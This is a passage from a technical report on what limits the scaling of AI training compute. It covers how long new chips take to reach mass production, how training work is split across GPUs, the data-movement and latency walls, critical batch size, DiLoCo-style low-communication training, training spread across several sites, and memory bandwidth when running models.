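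### From the laboratory to the factory

Past chip technologies took years or decades to go from a first working device to mass production. The dates below are approximate because people can disagree about which device came first.

| Technology | First demonstration | Mass production | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography, which prints the finest circuit patterns | 1986 | 2019 | 33 |
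| FinFET transistors | 1989 | 2011 | 22 |
| 3D flash memory, which stacks cells in layers | 2007 | 2013 | 6 |

Flash makers moved fastest because they were improving a product they already sold, using familiar materials. Thermodynamic chips built from ordinary transistors and analogue chips based on flash could follow a similar path. Superconducting computers would need new factories, cooling plants and memory.

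Better design tools, including AI, would shorten only part of the wait. Normal Computing produced CN101 within eight months of starting its ARIA project. SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI took about 16 months from hiring a team to finishing the design of Jalapeño, a conventional AI chip, and calls that extremely fast. It takes longer to make a device reliable, produce it cheaply in large numbers, and write software for it. For a technology whose best chips are still prototypes in 2026, large-scale use before the early 2030s would be quick by past standards.

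Even with mass production, a new kind of chip would take time to add much to the world's computing capacity. Suppose the new chips were ten times as efficient as GPUs in complete systems and, within a year, replaced GPUs for 5% of the power used for AI. Total computation would rise by a factor of 1.45. Training computation grows fivefold a year, and at that rate the same increase takes less than three months. One developer could gain much more by using all the new chips for a single project, but for training it would first need hardware that trains models better than GPUs do. A jump from unconventional hardware within the next year is very unlikely, and the most plausible early gains are in running models.

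## How does moving data limit the size of training runs?

GPUs will do most AI training for years to come, and developers get more computation largely by using more of them at once. The first Transformer, the design behind today's language models, trained on 8 GPUs for 12 hours in 2017. In 2024 Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 16,000 GPUs for around two months. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* notes that runs rarely exceed six months, because a longer run's hardware and software would go out of date. Further growth therefore depends heavily on larger clusters, which have to move more data.

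### Four ways to divide the work

Each training step has a forward pass, in which a batch of text goes through the model's layers, and a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change. These proposed changes are called gradients. The two passes take about 6 FLOP per weight for each token, 2 forward and 4 backward.

Falcon-180B, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, is an example of how developers divide this work. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Falcon LLM Team, 2023) reports that the model has 180 billion weights and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 NVIDIA A100 GPUs. Each step used about 4.2 million tokens. The team divided the work among the GPUs in three ways at once (64 × 8 × 8 = 4,096).

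The 64 refers to data parallelism. The cluster held 64 copies of the model, and each processed its own 65,536 tokens. At the end of the step, the copies added their gradients together so that they all made the same update, an operation called an all-reduce. Each GPU receives about two numbers for every weight it holds, because the GPUs exchange partial sums first and then finished sums.

The first 8 is pipeline parallelism. The team cut each copy's layers into eight consecutive stages and gave each stage to a different group of GPUs. A stage passes on one list of numbers per token, and a list of the same length returns in the backward pass. This takes little bandwidth, but stages sit idle while they wait for work. Operators reduce the waiting by cutting the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the stages. With p stages and m microbatches, the idle share of the time is

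(p − 1) / (p − 1 + m)

With eight stages, the idle share is 88% with one microbatch and 18% with 32. A newer schedule removes all the idle time by filling the gaps with gradient calculations that no other stage depends on, but it needs at least 15 microbatches for eight stages.

The second 8 is tensor parallelism, in which eight GPUs split every weight matrix between them. Each GPU multiplies by its own slice and gets only partial sums, so the eight must combine their results before the next block (a pair of large weight matrices) can start. They do this for every token, once per block in the forward pass and once per block in the backward pass.

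Expert parallelism applies only to mixture-of-experts models, also called sparse models. Their blocks contain several alternative sets of weights, called experts, and a small router that picks which experts each token uses. Different GPUs hold different experts, so tokens may have to travel to another GPU at every block. Falcon-180B has no experts, so it cannot use expert parallelism.

The table below gives the traffic for one Falcon GPU, calculated with the formulas in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024). The calculation uses the paper's figure of 12,288 numbers per token, with 16 bits per number, and assumes ten blocks per stage.

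| Method | What GPUs send | How often | Received per GPU per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | Gradients | Once per step | 11 GB |
| Pipeline parallelism | Each token's results | At each stage boundary, both directions | 0.4 GB |
| Tensor parallelism | Partial sums for each token | At each block, both directions | 56 GB |
| Expert parallelism | Each token's results | At each block, both directions | None for Falcon |

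At peak speed, an A100 takes 3.5 seconds to do its share of the arithmetic in one step. Moving 56 GB takes 0.2 seconds over the NVLink connections inside a server (300 GB/s each way), but 2.2 seconds over a typical network between servers (25 GB/s). Developers therefore usually keep tensor parallelism inside one server.

Combining the methods reduces total traffic. Traffic from data and pipeline parallelism grows in proportion to the number of copies or stages. Traffic from tensor parallelism grows only with the square root of the number of slices, if the GPUs split each matrix along both its rows and its columns. The number of GPUs in the cluster is the product of the numbers of copies, stages and slices. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph show that total traffic in a large cluster is lowest when the numbers of copies and stages each grow with the fourth root of the cluster's size and the number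 of slices grows with its square root. By that rule, a cluster 16 times as large as Falcon's would use 128 copies, 16 stages and 32 slices.

### Larger models, smaller pieces

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph asked how far this division can go if a run must finish in three months. They use a rule from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, that training on about 20 tokens per weight makes the best use of computation. Training a model with N weights then takes 6 × N × 20N, or 120N², FLOP.

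A model ten times as large also needs ten times the data, so training it takes 100 times the computation and, with the same deadline, 100 times as many GPUs. If the batch size stays the same, the run has ten times as many steps, and each step must finish in a tenth of the time. Each step involves ten times as much arithmetic, spread over 100 times as many GPUs, so each GPU does a tenth as much work per step.

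The roofline rule implies that small pieces of work are inefficient, because as a piece gets smaller, the amount of arithmetic shrinks faster than the amount of data moved. Below some size, the GPU spends more time waiting for data than calculating.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph built a simulator that tries every way of dividing a training run over a given cluster and picks the fastest. They define the efficient limit as the point where utilisation falls below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain. Ordinary (dense) models trained on H100s reach that limit at about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, which corresponds to a model with roughly 15 trillion weights. The simulation leaves out chip failures, so real clusters will do somewhat worse.

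By this definition, perfect links could speed up a well-planned run below the limit by at most 25%, which is less than training computation grows in two months. Past the limit, each additional GPU helps less than the one before. While bandwidth is the bottleneck, ten times as many GPUs do only about five times as much work.

### Why the faster chip reaches the limit first

Training runs on A100s stay efficient up to about 3 × 10^28 FLOP, a higher limit than on the newer H100s. The table below shows why. It treats a server of eight GPUs as one unit, because the links between servers are the tightest constraint.

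| Eight-GPU server, at 16 bits | A100 | H100 | H100 relative to A100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, FLOP/s | 2.5 × 10^15 | 7.9 × 10^15 | 3.2 |
| Memory bandwidth, numbers per second each way | 3.1 × 10^12 | 6.7 × 10^12 | 2.2 |
| Network bandwidth, numbers per second each way | 1.0 × 10^11 | 2.0 × 10^11 | 2.0 |
| Side of the smallest efficient weight matrix | 16,700 | 26,400 | 1.6 |
| Fewest tokens per multiplication | 401 | 591 | 1.5 |
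| Time for the smallest efficient multiplication | 89 µs | 104 µs | 1.2 |

The H100 server does arithmetic 3.2 times as fast as the A100 server but receives data only about twice as fast. To keep its arithmetic circuits busy, it has to do more arithmetic on each number it receives, which requires larger pieces of work. Its smallest efficient piece contains 3.7 times as much arithmetic as the A100's and takes about a sixth longer.

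A longer minimum time per piece means fewer steps in three months. The size of the largest efficient run is inversely proportional to the square of this time, so the H100's limit is about a quarter lower. For any run below both chips' limits, the H100 is still much better, because the run needs only about a third as many chips.

### The latency wall

Extra GPUs add bandwidth but do not reduce latency. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use this to derive a maximum run size that applies no matter how many GPUs a developer buys.

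With 20 tokens per weight and a batch of B tokens, a run has 20N/B steps. Each block has two matrix multiplications, and each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so a model with L blocks requires 4L operations one after another. (The backward pass has further multiplications, but they can run alongside these.) If each operation takes at least the latency t, the whole run takes at least 4L × t × 20N/B. This cannot exceed the time allowed for training, T, so

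N ≤ (T × B) / (80 × L × t)

Epoch AI assumes a 3-month run (7.9 million seconds), a batch size of 4 million tokens, 120 blocks and a latency of 9 microseconds. These values give a model with N = 3.7 × 10^14 weights, or about 400 trillion. Training it would take 120N² FLOP, about 2 × 10^31, over nearly two billion steps of 4.3 milliseconds each.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, however small, on an A100 running NVIDIA's standard software. They allow about the same again for the network, which brings the total to 9 microseconds. Current training runs are far from this limit. They estimate that one multiplication in Falcon's training took about a millisecond, over 100 times the assumed latency.

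Because computation grows with the square of N, doubling the batch, halving the number of blocks or halving the latency would each quadruple the computation at which a training run hits the wall. Errors in the inputs are magnified in the same way, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph stress that the result is approximate. Even with unlimited bandwidth, latency would start to leave GPUs idle well before the wall, at about 3 × 10^30 FLOP, because an efficient pipeline sends many microbatches through each GPU in turn, and each one adds its own delay.

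### A second estimate of the wall

Epoch AI's 2024 report on how far training could grow by 2030 puts the wall between 3 × 10^30 and 1 × 10^32 FLOP. That range includes the earlier figure of 2 × 10^31, but the agreement is partly luck, because large differences in the inputs cancel. The table compares the simple derivation with one worked case from that report.

| Input | Simple derivation | Case from the 2030 report | Effect on N |
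|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 3 months | 9 months | Multiplies by 3 |
| Batch | 4 million tokens | 60 million tokens | Multiplies by 15 |
| Latency per layer and step | 36 µs | 400 µs | Divides by 11 |
| Layers | 120 | about 680 | Divides by 6 |
| Largest run | 2 × 10^31 FLOP | 7 × 10^30 FLOP | |

The batch size of 60 million tokens is a rumoured figure for OpenAI's GPT-4. The number of layers is higher because, in the report, depth grows with model size, as it did in DeepMind's experiments.

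The 2030 report's latency per layer is higher for two reasons. The report counts four multiplications per layer instead of two, because it includes the part of the Transformer that relates words to one another. It also assumes that messages between servers pass through a tree of switches, so the delay grows with the number of servers. It calculates that an all-reduce across 16 servers takes 50 microseconds, so the eight in each layer take 400. If communication stayed inside single servers, the latency would be about 110 microseconds per layer, and the wall would be near 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

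The published range also allows batch size to grow with the cube root of model size, which raises the limit on the size of training runs, and it reflects uncertainty about the other inputs.

### How large can a batch be?

Both limits depend more on the batch size than on any other choice a developer makes. A gradient is an estimate based on a sample of text, and a larger sample makes it less noisy. While the estimate is very noisy, doubling the batch nearly halves the number of steps a model needs. Above a point called the critical batch size, the estimate is already accurate enough that a larger batch reduces the number of steps only slightly.

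In 2018, Sam McCandlish and colleagues proposed a formula for how the progress from one training step depends on batch size. It divides the greatest possible progress by (1 + s/B), where B is the batch size and s measures how noisy the gradients are. A batch of size s gives half the maximum, and a batch four times as large gives 80%. Noise matters more as a model improves, because its remaining errors are harder to detect. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph infer that the critical batch size grows with the cube root of the model's size, which gives about 27 million tokens for a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP.

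Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024) measured the critical batch size directly in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, using models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights. They counted the steps a model needed to reach a target accuracy with different batch sizes, and defined the critical size as the one where the model needs 20% more steps than it would under perfect scaling. The critical batch size rose when they trained one model on more data, but hardly changed when they trained models of different sizes on the same 3 billion tokens. In Epoch AI's version of their result, the critical batch size is 17.75 × D^0.47 tokens, where D is the number of training tokens.

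For a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP, this formula gives a batch size of about 105 million tokens, four times Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's assumption. Epoch AI calculates that utilisation would then start to fall at around 3 × 10^30 FLOP, 150 times the size of that run. The gain is so large because a larger batch permits a larger run, which uses more data, which permits a still larger batch.

This estimate is weak because it extrapolates far beyond the data. Zhang and colleagues used at most about 25 billion tokens, and a run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP needs about 10,000 times as many. If the exponent beyond their data were 0.42 instead of 0.47, the batch would be 1.6 times smaller and the efficient limit at least 2.5 times lower. The formula's constant is also uncertain. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) attributes a value of 22.91 to the same work, and uses batches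 20% smaller than the formula gives as a precaution.

A 2024 paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek reports even faster growth in batch size, which would raise the efficient limit to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider this rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models trained on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Zhang and colleagues' experiments are the better guide because they separate the effects of data and model size, and their results suggest that 2 × 10^28 FLOP is too low.

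### Tokens, depth and experts

Many developers train on more than 20 tokens per weight, because smaller models trained on more data are cheaper to run. Falcon-180B followed the 20-token rule almost exactly, but Epoch AI's estimate for Llama 3.1 405B implies about 40. At a fixed batch size, doubling the tokens per weight halves the latency wall, because the same computation then takes more steps. The effect is smaller if the batch grows too. Zhang and colleagues found that more data permits a larger batch, and by their formula, twice the data takes only 1.4 times as many steps.

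Developers could instead train a larger model on less data. That raises the limit on the size of training runs but uses computation less efficiently, and Epoch AI found little to gain from it.

Latency would slow wider, shallower models less, but there is little evidence about how deep models need to be. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph fitted a curve to DeepMind's models and found that the number of layers grew roughly as the number of weights to the power of 0.27, but nobody had tested whether this was the best choice. Researchers have removed up to half of the middle layers from trained models with only a small loss of quality, though this does not prove that a model can learn as well without those layers. More encouragingly, Zhang and colleagues found that a model enlarged fourfold could use equally large batches whether they had made it wider or deeper.

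Sparse models could move the limits in either direction. If each token uses one of E experts, a step takes 1/E as much arithmetic as in a dense model with the same total number of weights. The latency formula limits the number of weights, so the largest possible run shrinks by a factor of E unless something else changes. Making the batch √E times as large would cancel this reduction, so a model with 16 experts would need a batch four times as large.

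Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume this growth in their simulations but admit the evidence for it is weak. Their limits on efficient training for sparse models are 7 × 10^28 FLOP on H100s and 2 × 10^29 on A100s, both higher than for dense models. These limits assume that each token goes to a single expert. Models that send each token to several experts have to combine the experts' outputs, which adds traffic much like that of tensor parallelism. It is also uncertain whether the 20-token rule applies to sparse models. If the right amount of data depends only on the weights each token uses, sparse models need fewer steps and the wall is no lower than for dense ones.

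### When the model writes its own training data

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's model does not cover reinforcement learning, in which an AI model produces attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight and learning from it takes 6, so generation accounts for a quarter of the arithmetic if training uses every attempt once. Generation can still take most of the time, because chips use little of their arithmetic capacity when generating text.

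Generation requires sending much less data between groups of chips, because each group can work on its own attempts and needs only new weights after each update. Latency is a bigger problem, because each attempt is a long chain of tokens. With 120 blocks and 9 microseconds per multiplication, a token takes at least 2.2 milliseconds, so an attempt of 100,000 tokens takes at least 216 seconds. Sending a trillion 8-bit weights to a group in that time requires under 5 GB/s, a twentieth of the network bandwidth of one Blackwell Ultra.

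If every update waited for attempts of this length, three months would allow about 36,500 updates, compared with nearly two billion steps at the ordinary latency wall. To reach 2 × 10^31 FLOP, each update would have to use about as much computation as all of Grok 4's training. Developers can relax this limit by starting new attempts before an update is finished, but the model then learns from the output of an older version of itself. They can also generate more attempts per update, which helps only while the extra attempts add useful information. This limit is the critical batch size, and Zhang and colleagues' measurements do not establish its size for reinforcement learning.

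### The forecast so far

In November 2024, Epoch AI expected training runs to reach the efficient limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP in around three years, but by its own figures it would take closer to four. The largest known run had used about 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so reaching the limit would require a 400-fold increase, which takes 3.7 years at fivefold annual growth and 4.3 years at fourfold.

Grok 4 then reached an estimated 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2025, which brought growth back in line with the original forecast. If training compute grew fivefold a year from that point, the largest run in October 2026 would use nearly 4 × 10^27 FLOP, about a fifth of the efficient limit. The table shows the same calculation for the other limits.

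| Limit | FLOP | Multiple of Grok 4 | Date at 5× a year | Date at 4× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient limit, H100s, 3 months | 2 × 10^28 | 40 | Late 2027 | Early 2028 |
| Same, 9 months | 2 × 10^29 | 360 | Early 2029 | Late 2029 |
| Efficient limit with Zhang and colleagues' batches, 3 months | 3 × 10^30 | 6,000 | Late 2030 | Late 2031 |
| Latency wall, 3 months | 2 × 10^31 | 40,000 | Early 2032 | Early 2033 |

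The second row matters because runs are getting longer. Tripling the duration raises the efficient limit ninefold, since each step can take longer and fewer GPUs need to share the work. Any part of Grok 4's total that went into reinforcement learning also counts less towards these limits. The date in the first row is therefore probably too early, even without better links between chips.

Money may run out before any of the later dates. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that a run of 10^30 FLOP would have cost over a trillion dollars at September 2024 H100 rental prices.

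## How much could better links, or less communication, add to training?

Perfect links can speed up a training run on a fixed set of chips by a factor of at most 1 / utilisation, which is 2.5 for a run at 40% of peak. Developers can get part of that gain by installing better links or by changing the training method so that chips exchange less data.

### The ceiling on present runs

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a well-documented example from 2024. Epoch AI estimates that training it took 4 × 10^25 FLOP over 72 days on 16,000 H100s. Those chips could have done about 10^26 FLOP in that time, so utilisation was about 40%, and Meta reported 38 to 43%. Leading developers have since published less, though Meta reported in 2025 that the 32,000 GPUs training Llama 4 Behemoth each did 3.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s, about 20% of an H100's 8-bit peak. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*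 (2025) gives a range of 17 to 55% for notable runs and assumes 30% for a very large future one.

| Run | Utilisation | Largest possible speedup | Months of trend at 5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest in Epoch AI's range | 17% | 5.9× | 13 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | 20% | 5.1× | 12 |
| Epoch AI's assumption for a future run | 30% | 3.3× | 9 |
| GPT-4 (estimate) | 34% | 2.9× | 8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 40% | 2.5× | 7 |
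| Highest in Epoch AI's range | 55% | 1.8× | 4 |

Better links would achieve much less than this. Behemoth's 20% looks especially low because it is measured against the 8-bit peak, while 8-bit training usually does some arithmetic at higher precision. Even in good conditions, chips reach only 80 to 85% of their claimed peak, which lowers Llama 3.1's maximum speedup from 2.5 times to about 2 times. Failures, uneven loads and gaps in the pipeline cause some of the remaining loss.

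Suppose avoidable causes took up half of Llama 3.1's training time, and links caused half of that loss. Perfect links would then save a quarter of the time and make the run 1.33 times as fast, a gain equal to two months of progress at the trend rate. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's simulations, described in the previous section, suggest that well-planned runs of today's size would become at most 1.25 times as fast.

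### Room for larger runs

The maximum speedup from better links rises as utilisation falls, which would happen in training runs above the efficient limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Beyond that limit, ten times as many GPUs do only about five times as much work, so unlimited bandwidth would roughly double the cluster's speed. No known run is that large. For now, better links would mainly raise the size of the largest feasible run.

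Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated H100 clusters with two improvements. One let any number of GPUs exchange data at NVLink speed, and the other cut every latency to a tenth. Neither helped much alone, but together they raised the limit on efficient training from 2 × 10^28 to about 5 × 10^31 FLOP, a 2,500-fold increase. Training computation would have to grow fivefold a year for almost five years to reach the new limit, and a run of that size would cost over 50 trillion dollars at 2024 rental prices. In their conclusion, they are more cautious and allow for at most a hundredfold increase, which matches the effect of latency alone.

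Epoch AI also considers unlimited bandwidth combined with a tenfold cut in latency. The latency wall is inversely proportional to the square of latency, so it would rise from 2 × 10^31 to 2 × 10^33 FLOP. Efficient training could reach about a ninth of that, according to Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula.

A tenfold cut in latency is optimistic. About half of the assumed 9 microseconds comes from the GPU and its software, so even a network with no delay would only halve the total and raise the latency wall fourfold. Latency has also improved more slowly since 2017 than any other hardware measure that Epoch AI compared.

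Increasing bandwidth is easier than reducing latency. NVIDIA has already sold a version of its H100 system, the SuperPOD, with 4.5 times the bandwidth between servers, and Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimate that it could efficiently train models using up to about 10^30 FLOP. The side length of the smallest weight matrix that a server can handle efficiently is inversely proportional to network bandwidth, so developers can cut each matrix into about 20 (4.5²) times as many pieces. Each copy of the model is then spread across enough chips for its weights to fit in on-chip memory, which also removes the HBM bottleneck and leaves latency as the limit.

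### The links now arriving

Chip makers are enlarging the groups of chips that exchange data at the highest speed. A standard H100 server links eight GPUs by NVLink, a Blackwell rack links 72, and NVIDIA has announced a rack with 144 GPU packages for 2027. NVIDIA's Rubin doubles the NVLink bandwidth per chip to 1.8 TB/s each way, but it also does 8-bit arithmetic 3.5 times as fast, so an 8-bit job must do 1.75 times as many operations on each byte that arrives to keep the chip busy. At 16 bits, bandwidth grows slightly more than arithmetic speed.

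NVLink runs over copper cables inside the rack, and at these speeds copper reaches only a couple of metres. Owners can't turn old eight-GPU servers into a 72-GPU rack by adding cables, because the links are part of the machine's design. Larger groups of linked GPUs therefore arrive at the ordinary pace of new chip generations, and most of their benefit is already included in the fivefold trend.

Beyond the rack, data travels as light. In most networks, electrical signals from the switch chip cross a lossy stretch of circuit board to a plug-in module at the edge of the switch, which converts them to optical signals. Co-packaged optics put the converter beside the chip. NVIDIA announced its first such switches in March 2025, with the Ethernet version due in 2026. By its figures, a port carrying 1.6 terabits per second (Tbit/s) needs 9 watts, compared with 30 for a plug-in module. That is 5.6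 picojoules per bit instead of 19.

Co-packaged optics would save little power compared with what the GPUs use. A network with three layers of switches has about five switch ports per GPU. At Blackwell Ultra's 0.8 Tbit/s, the saving would be about 50 watts per GPU, less than 4% of the chip's 1,400 watts. If an operator used the saved power to run more GPUs, the gain would equal about nine days of growth at the trend rate. Operators could install the new switches in an existing cluster because they are separate from the servers, but the servers' network cards would still limit each GPU's bandwidth. Co-packaged optics also do not shorten the time light takes to travel through the fibre.

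Optical circuit switches avoid converting light to electrical signals. Tiny mirrors steer each beam from one fibre to another, so the switch adds almost no delay and works at whatever speed the equipment at the two ends supports. But moving the mirrors takes milliseconds, which is far too slow for redirecting individual messages, so operators set the connections before a job and change them when a machine fails. Google has used these switches since 2020 to join blocks of 64 TPUs, its own AI chips, into systems of 4,096, and reports that the optics use less than 3% of the system's power. Its Ironwood generation, announced in 2025, links 9,216 chips this way. Optical circuit switches can also replace the top layer of an ordinary data-centre network, but Google made that change several years ago and already has the benefit.

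### Training with fewer exchanges

Software can change faster than cables. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) introduced a form of data parallelism in which the copies of a model combine their work once in many steps instead of at every step.

Each group of chips, which may be a whole data centre, starts from the same weights and trains its own copy on its own share of the data. After H steps it subtracts the old weights from its new ones, and the groups average these differences:

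average change = (1/M) × sum over the M groups of (new weights − old shared weights)

The method treats this average as if it were one large gradient. It moves the shared weights in that direction, adds some momentum from earlier rounds, and sends the result to every group for the next round. Traffic between groups falls by a factor of H. In the original experiments, training with eight groups did as well as ordinary training, with 500 times less communication.

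DiLoCo cuts only the traffic between copies of the model. In the Falcon example, the traffic from tensor parallelism was five times as large, and DiLoCo wouldn't reduce it. DiLoCo also doesn't reduce the number of sequential steps, so by itself it doesn't move the latency wall. It might help indirectly, because larger batches push the wall back, and *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) found that DiLoCo works well with larger batches than ordinary training does.

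The original method sends the whole model in one burst. A 2025 successor, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the weights into pieces and sends them at different times while training continues. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Decoupled DiLoCo Team, 2026) describes a later version in which the groups no longer wait for one another. At each step, every group sends one of 24 pieces to a coordinating program. The program waits briefly, then merges the pieces that have arrived, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data. A group that breaks down misses a few rounds and later rejoins.

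*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) compares its method with ordinary training on a model of 5 billion weights and a trillion tokens. Average scores were 69.8 against 70.1 on text tasks and 58.8 against 58.7 on images, no meaningful difference. In a simulation with eight sites, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), while ordinary training needed 198. Google also trained a model of 12 billion weights across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. The speedup is this large because conventional synchronisation is very slow over such links, and it doesn't measure speed inside a well-connected cluster.

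Tolerating failures is a more general benefit. The Decoupled DiLoCo Team simulated clusters in which each chip fails once a year on average. The table shows the share of time these clusters spent on useful steps.

| Chips | Ordinary training, stops at each failure | Ordinary training, continues on the remaining chips | Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |

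The fairer comparison for the 88% is the 58%, not the 27% used in Douillard's announcement, because Google already trains models in the more flexible way. The gain is then 1.5-fold at 1.2 million chips, equal to about three months of the trend, and 1.1-fold at 150,000 chips, equal to less than one month. The simulation also assumes a high failure rate. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one per GPU about every six years. At that rate, a cluster would need about seven million chips to fail as often as the simulated cluster of 1.2 million.

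The largest tests are still much smaller than frontier training runs. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a 72-billion-weight model that volunteers trained over ordinary internet connections and that is broadly competitive with centrally trained models of similar size. *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025), which presents the method behind it, reports at most 20 copies of the model, 30 steps between exchanges and about a trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thousandth of what Grok 4's training used.

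### The loss in quality

When groups train separately, their copies of the model drift apart, and the average of several good updates can be worse than any one of them. To measure this effect, Charles and colleagues trained with 30 steps between exchanges and compared the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, with that of ordinary training on the same data.

| Weights in the model | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
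|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 180 million | +0.3% | +1.1% | +2.3% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty shrinks as models grow, and with two copies it disappears. Charles and colleagues predicted this from smaller models and confirmed it at 4 and 10 billion weights.

Making up a 1.1% difference in loss would take about 25% more computation. This estimate comes from the same experiments, in which going from 1.3 to 2.4 billion weights took 3.4 times as much computation and lowered the loss of ordinary training by only 5.4%. The comparison slightly favors DiLoCo, because well-connected clusters could also adopt its occasional momentum step. A single copy trained with that step did better than ordinary training at every size, although it saves no communication.

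Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) uses the same data to estimate that going from one copy to eight reduces quality as much as losing a third of the computation, so the run needs 1.5 times as much to catch up. If every eightfold increase in copies multiplies the computation needed by another 1.5, 10,000 copies would need six times as much. Epoch AI calls this extrapolation naive, and it may overstate the extra computation large models need, since the penalty shrinks as models grow.

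Better ways of averaging may also help. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (Horoi, Thérien and colleagues, 2026) tests a method called IsoLoCo with up to 128 copies. IsoLoCo breaks the combined change to each weight matrix into separate directions and gives them all the same strength, so that a few do not dominate. It beat DiLoCo by a margin that grew with the number of copies, and it closed much of the gap to ordinary training. The models had at most about a billion weights. The tests were demanding, however, because the copies split a batch of fixed size. With 128 copies and a batch of 524,000 tokens, each copy saw only about 4,000 tokens per step.

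### One run across several sites

Developers already train models across more than one data centre. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) names GPT-4.5 and Gemini 1.5 as examples, though the distances between the data centres are not public. Local power shortages are the main reason to spread training out further.

Ordinary data parallelism can work over long distances if the sites have enough fibre between them. Epoch AI's 2024 report on growth to 2030 began by assuming a single 51.2 Tbit/s switch for each link. Exchanging the gradients of a model with 16 trillion weights would then take about 5 seconds. A 300-day run could fit about five million updates, which at 60 million tokens per update is enough for 3 × 10^28 FLOP.

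Doubling the bandwidth doubles the largest possible run. A model 1.4 times as large needs 1.4 times as many updates and sends 1.4 times as much data in each, so its total traffic doubles along with its computation. Epoch AI expected more and faster switches to provide 4 to 20 petabits per second (Pbit/s, a thousand Tbit/s) between sites by 2030, enough, it says, for runs of 3 × 10^29 to 2 × 10^31 FLOP. Scaling up the single-switch case gives 2 × 10^30 to 1 × 10^31 FLOP. The published range is wider, most likely because it also allows for shorter runs. Distance matters less, since even an 11,000-kilometre loop, which delays each update by 110 milliseconds, would permit a run of 6 × 10^31 FLOP.

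Epoch AI later analysed a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run of 5 × 10^28 FLOP, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States. A 4,800-kilometre ring of fibre would connect the sites at 6 Pbit/s. The model has 72 trillion weights, of which each token uses 4 trillion, and each update takes 4.8 seconds to compute. Sending the gradients takes 190 milliseconds, plus 24 milliseconds for the signal to travel. Even if no communication overlapped with computation, a 100-day run would take less than five extra days.

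The weakest assumption is a batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which Epoch AI extrapolated from much smaller runs. DeepSeek-V3 used at most 63 million. With a batch of that size, each update would take 0.27 seconds to compute, and the same exchange would lengthen the run by up to 80%. More fibre could remove most of this delay, but the signal's travel time would still add about 9% unless it overlapped with computation.

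Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, compared with about $90 billion for the buildings and $150 billion for the computers. At those prices, DiLoCo makes little financial sense for a developer who can lay fibre, because it could save at most $410 million, while wasting 1% of the computers' work would cost $1.5 billion. By Epoch AI's rule for the loss in quality, 23 copies would need about 1.8 times as much computation. Low-communication training makes more sense where existing sites don't yet have enough fibre between them, or where spare chips are available only part of the time. In one of the Decoupled DiLoCo Team's experiments, a run on four groups of chips had twelve more groups available for half of its computation. It finished in 62% of the time it would have taken without them, with no loss in quality, while ordinary training with the same extra chips took 80%.

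Pooling chips over the public internet is unlikely to produce a sudden leap. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, about 50 times as many as the largest data centre had. But most of them are busy and belong to competing companies. The largest active volunteer network was about 300 times slower than a frontier data centre. Volunteer runs were growing about twentyfold a year, and at that rate would take more than five years to catch up.

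A company could gain much more quickly by pooling its own sites. If it has four equal data centres and uses only one for its largest run, joining them gives that run four times the chips. With DiLoCo over existing connections, lost quality reduces the gain to about threefold by the same rule, which equals eight months of growth at the trend rate. The company would have to stop using the other three sites to serve customers and run experiments, and it could do this only once.

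## How much have better memory and links added to running models?

Most of the data centres that a company could use for one giant training run are running trained models for customers. Memory often limits how fast those models run, because the chips must read the weights again for every token. Recent chips have improved more at running models than the increase in their FLOP/s would suggest.

### A trillion weights for every token

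Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* analyzes Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, running on a rack of 72 GB200s. (The GB200 is the first Blackwell chip in its rack version, and the GB300 is the rack version of Blackwell Ultra.) At 4 bits each, the weights fill 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory delivers 576 TB/s, so reading all the weights once takes 0.87 milliseconds. Generating text requires one such pass per token.

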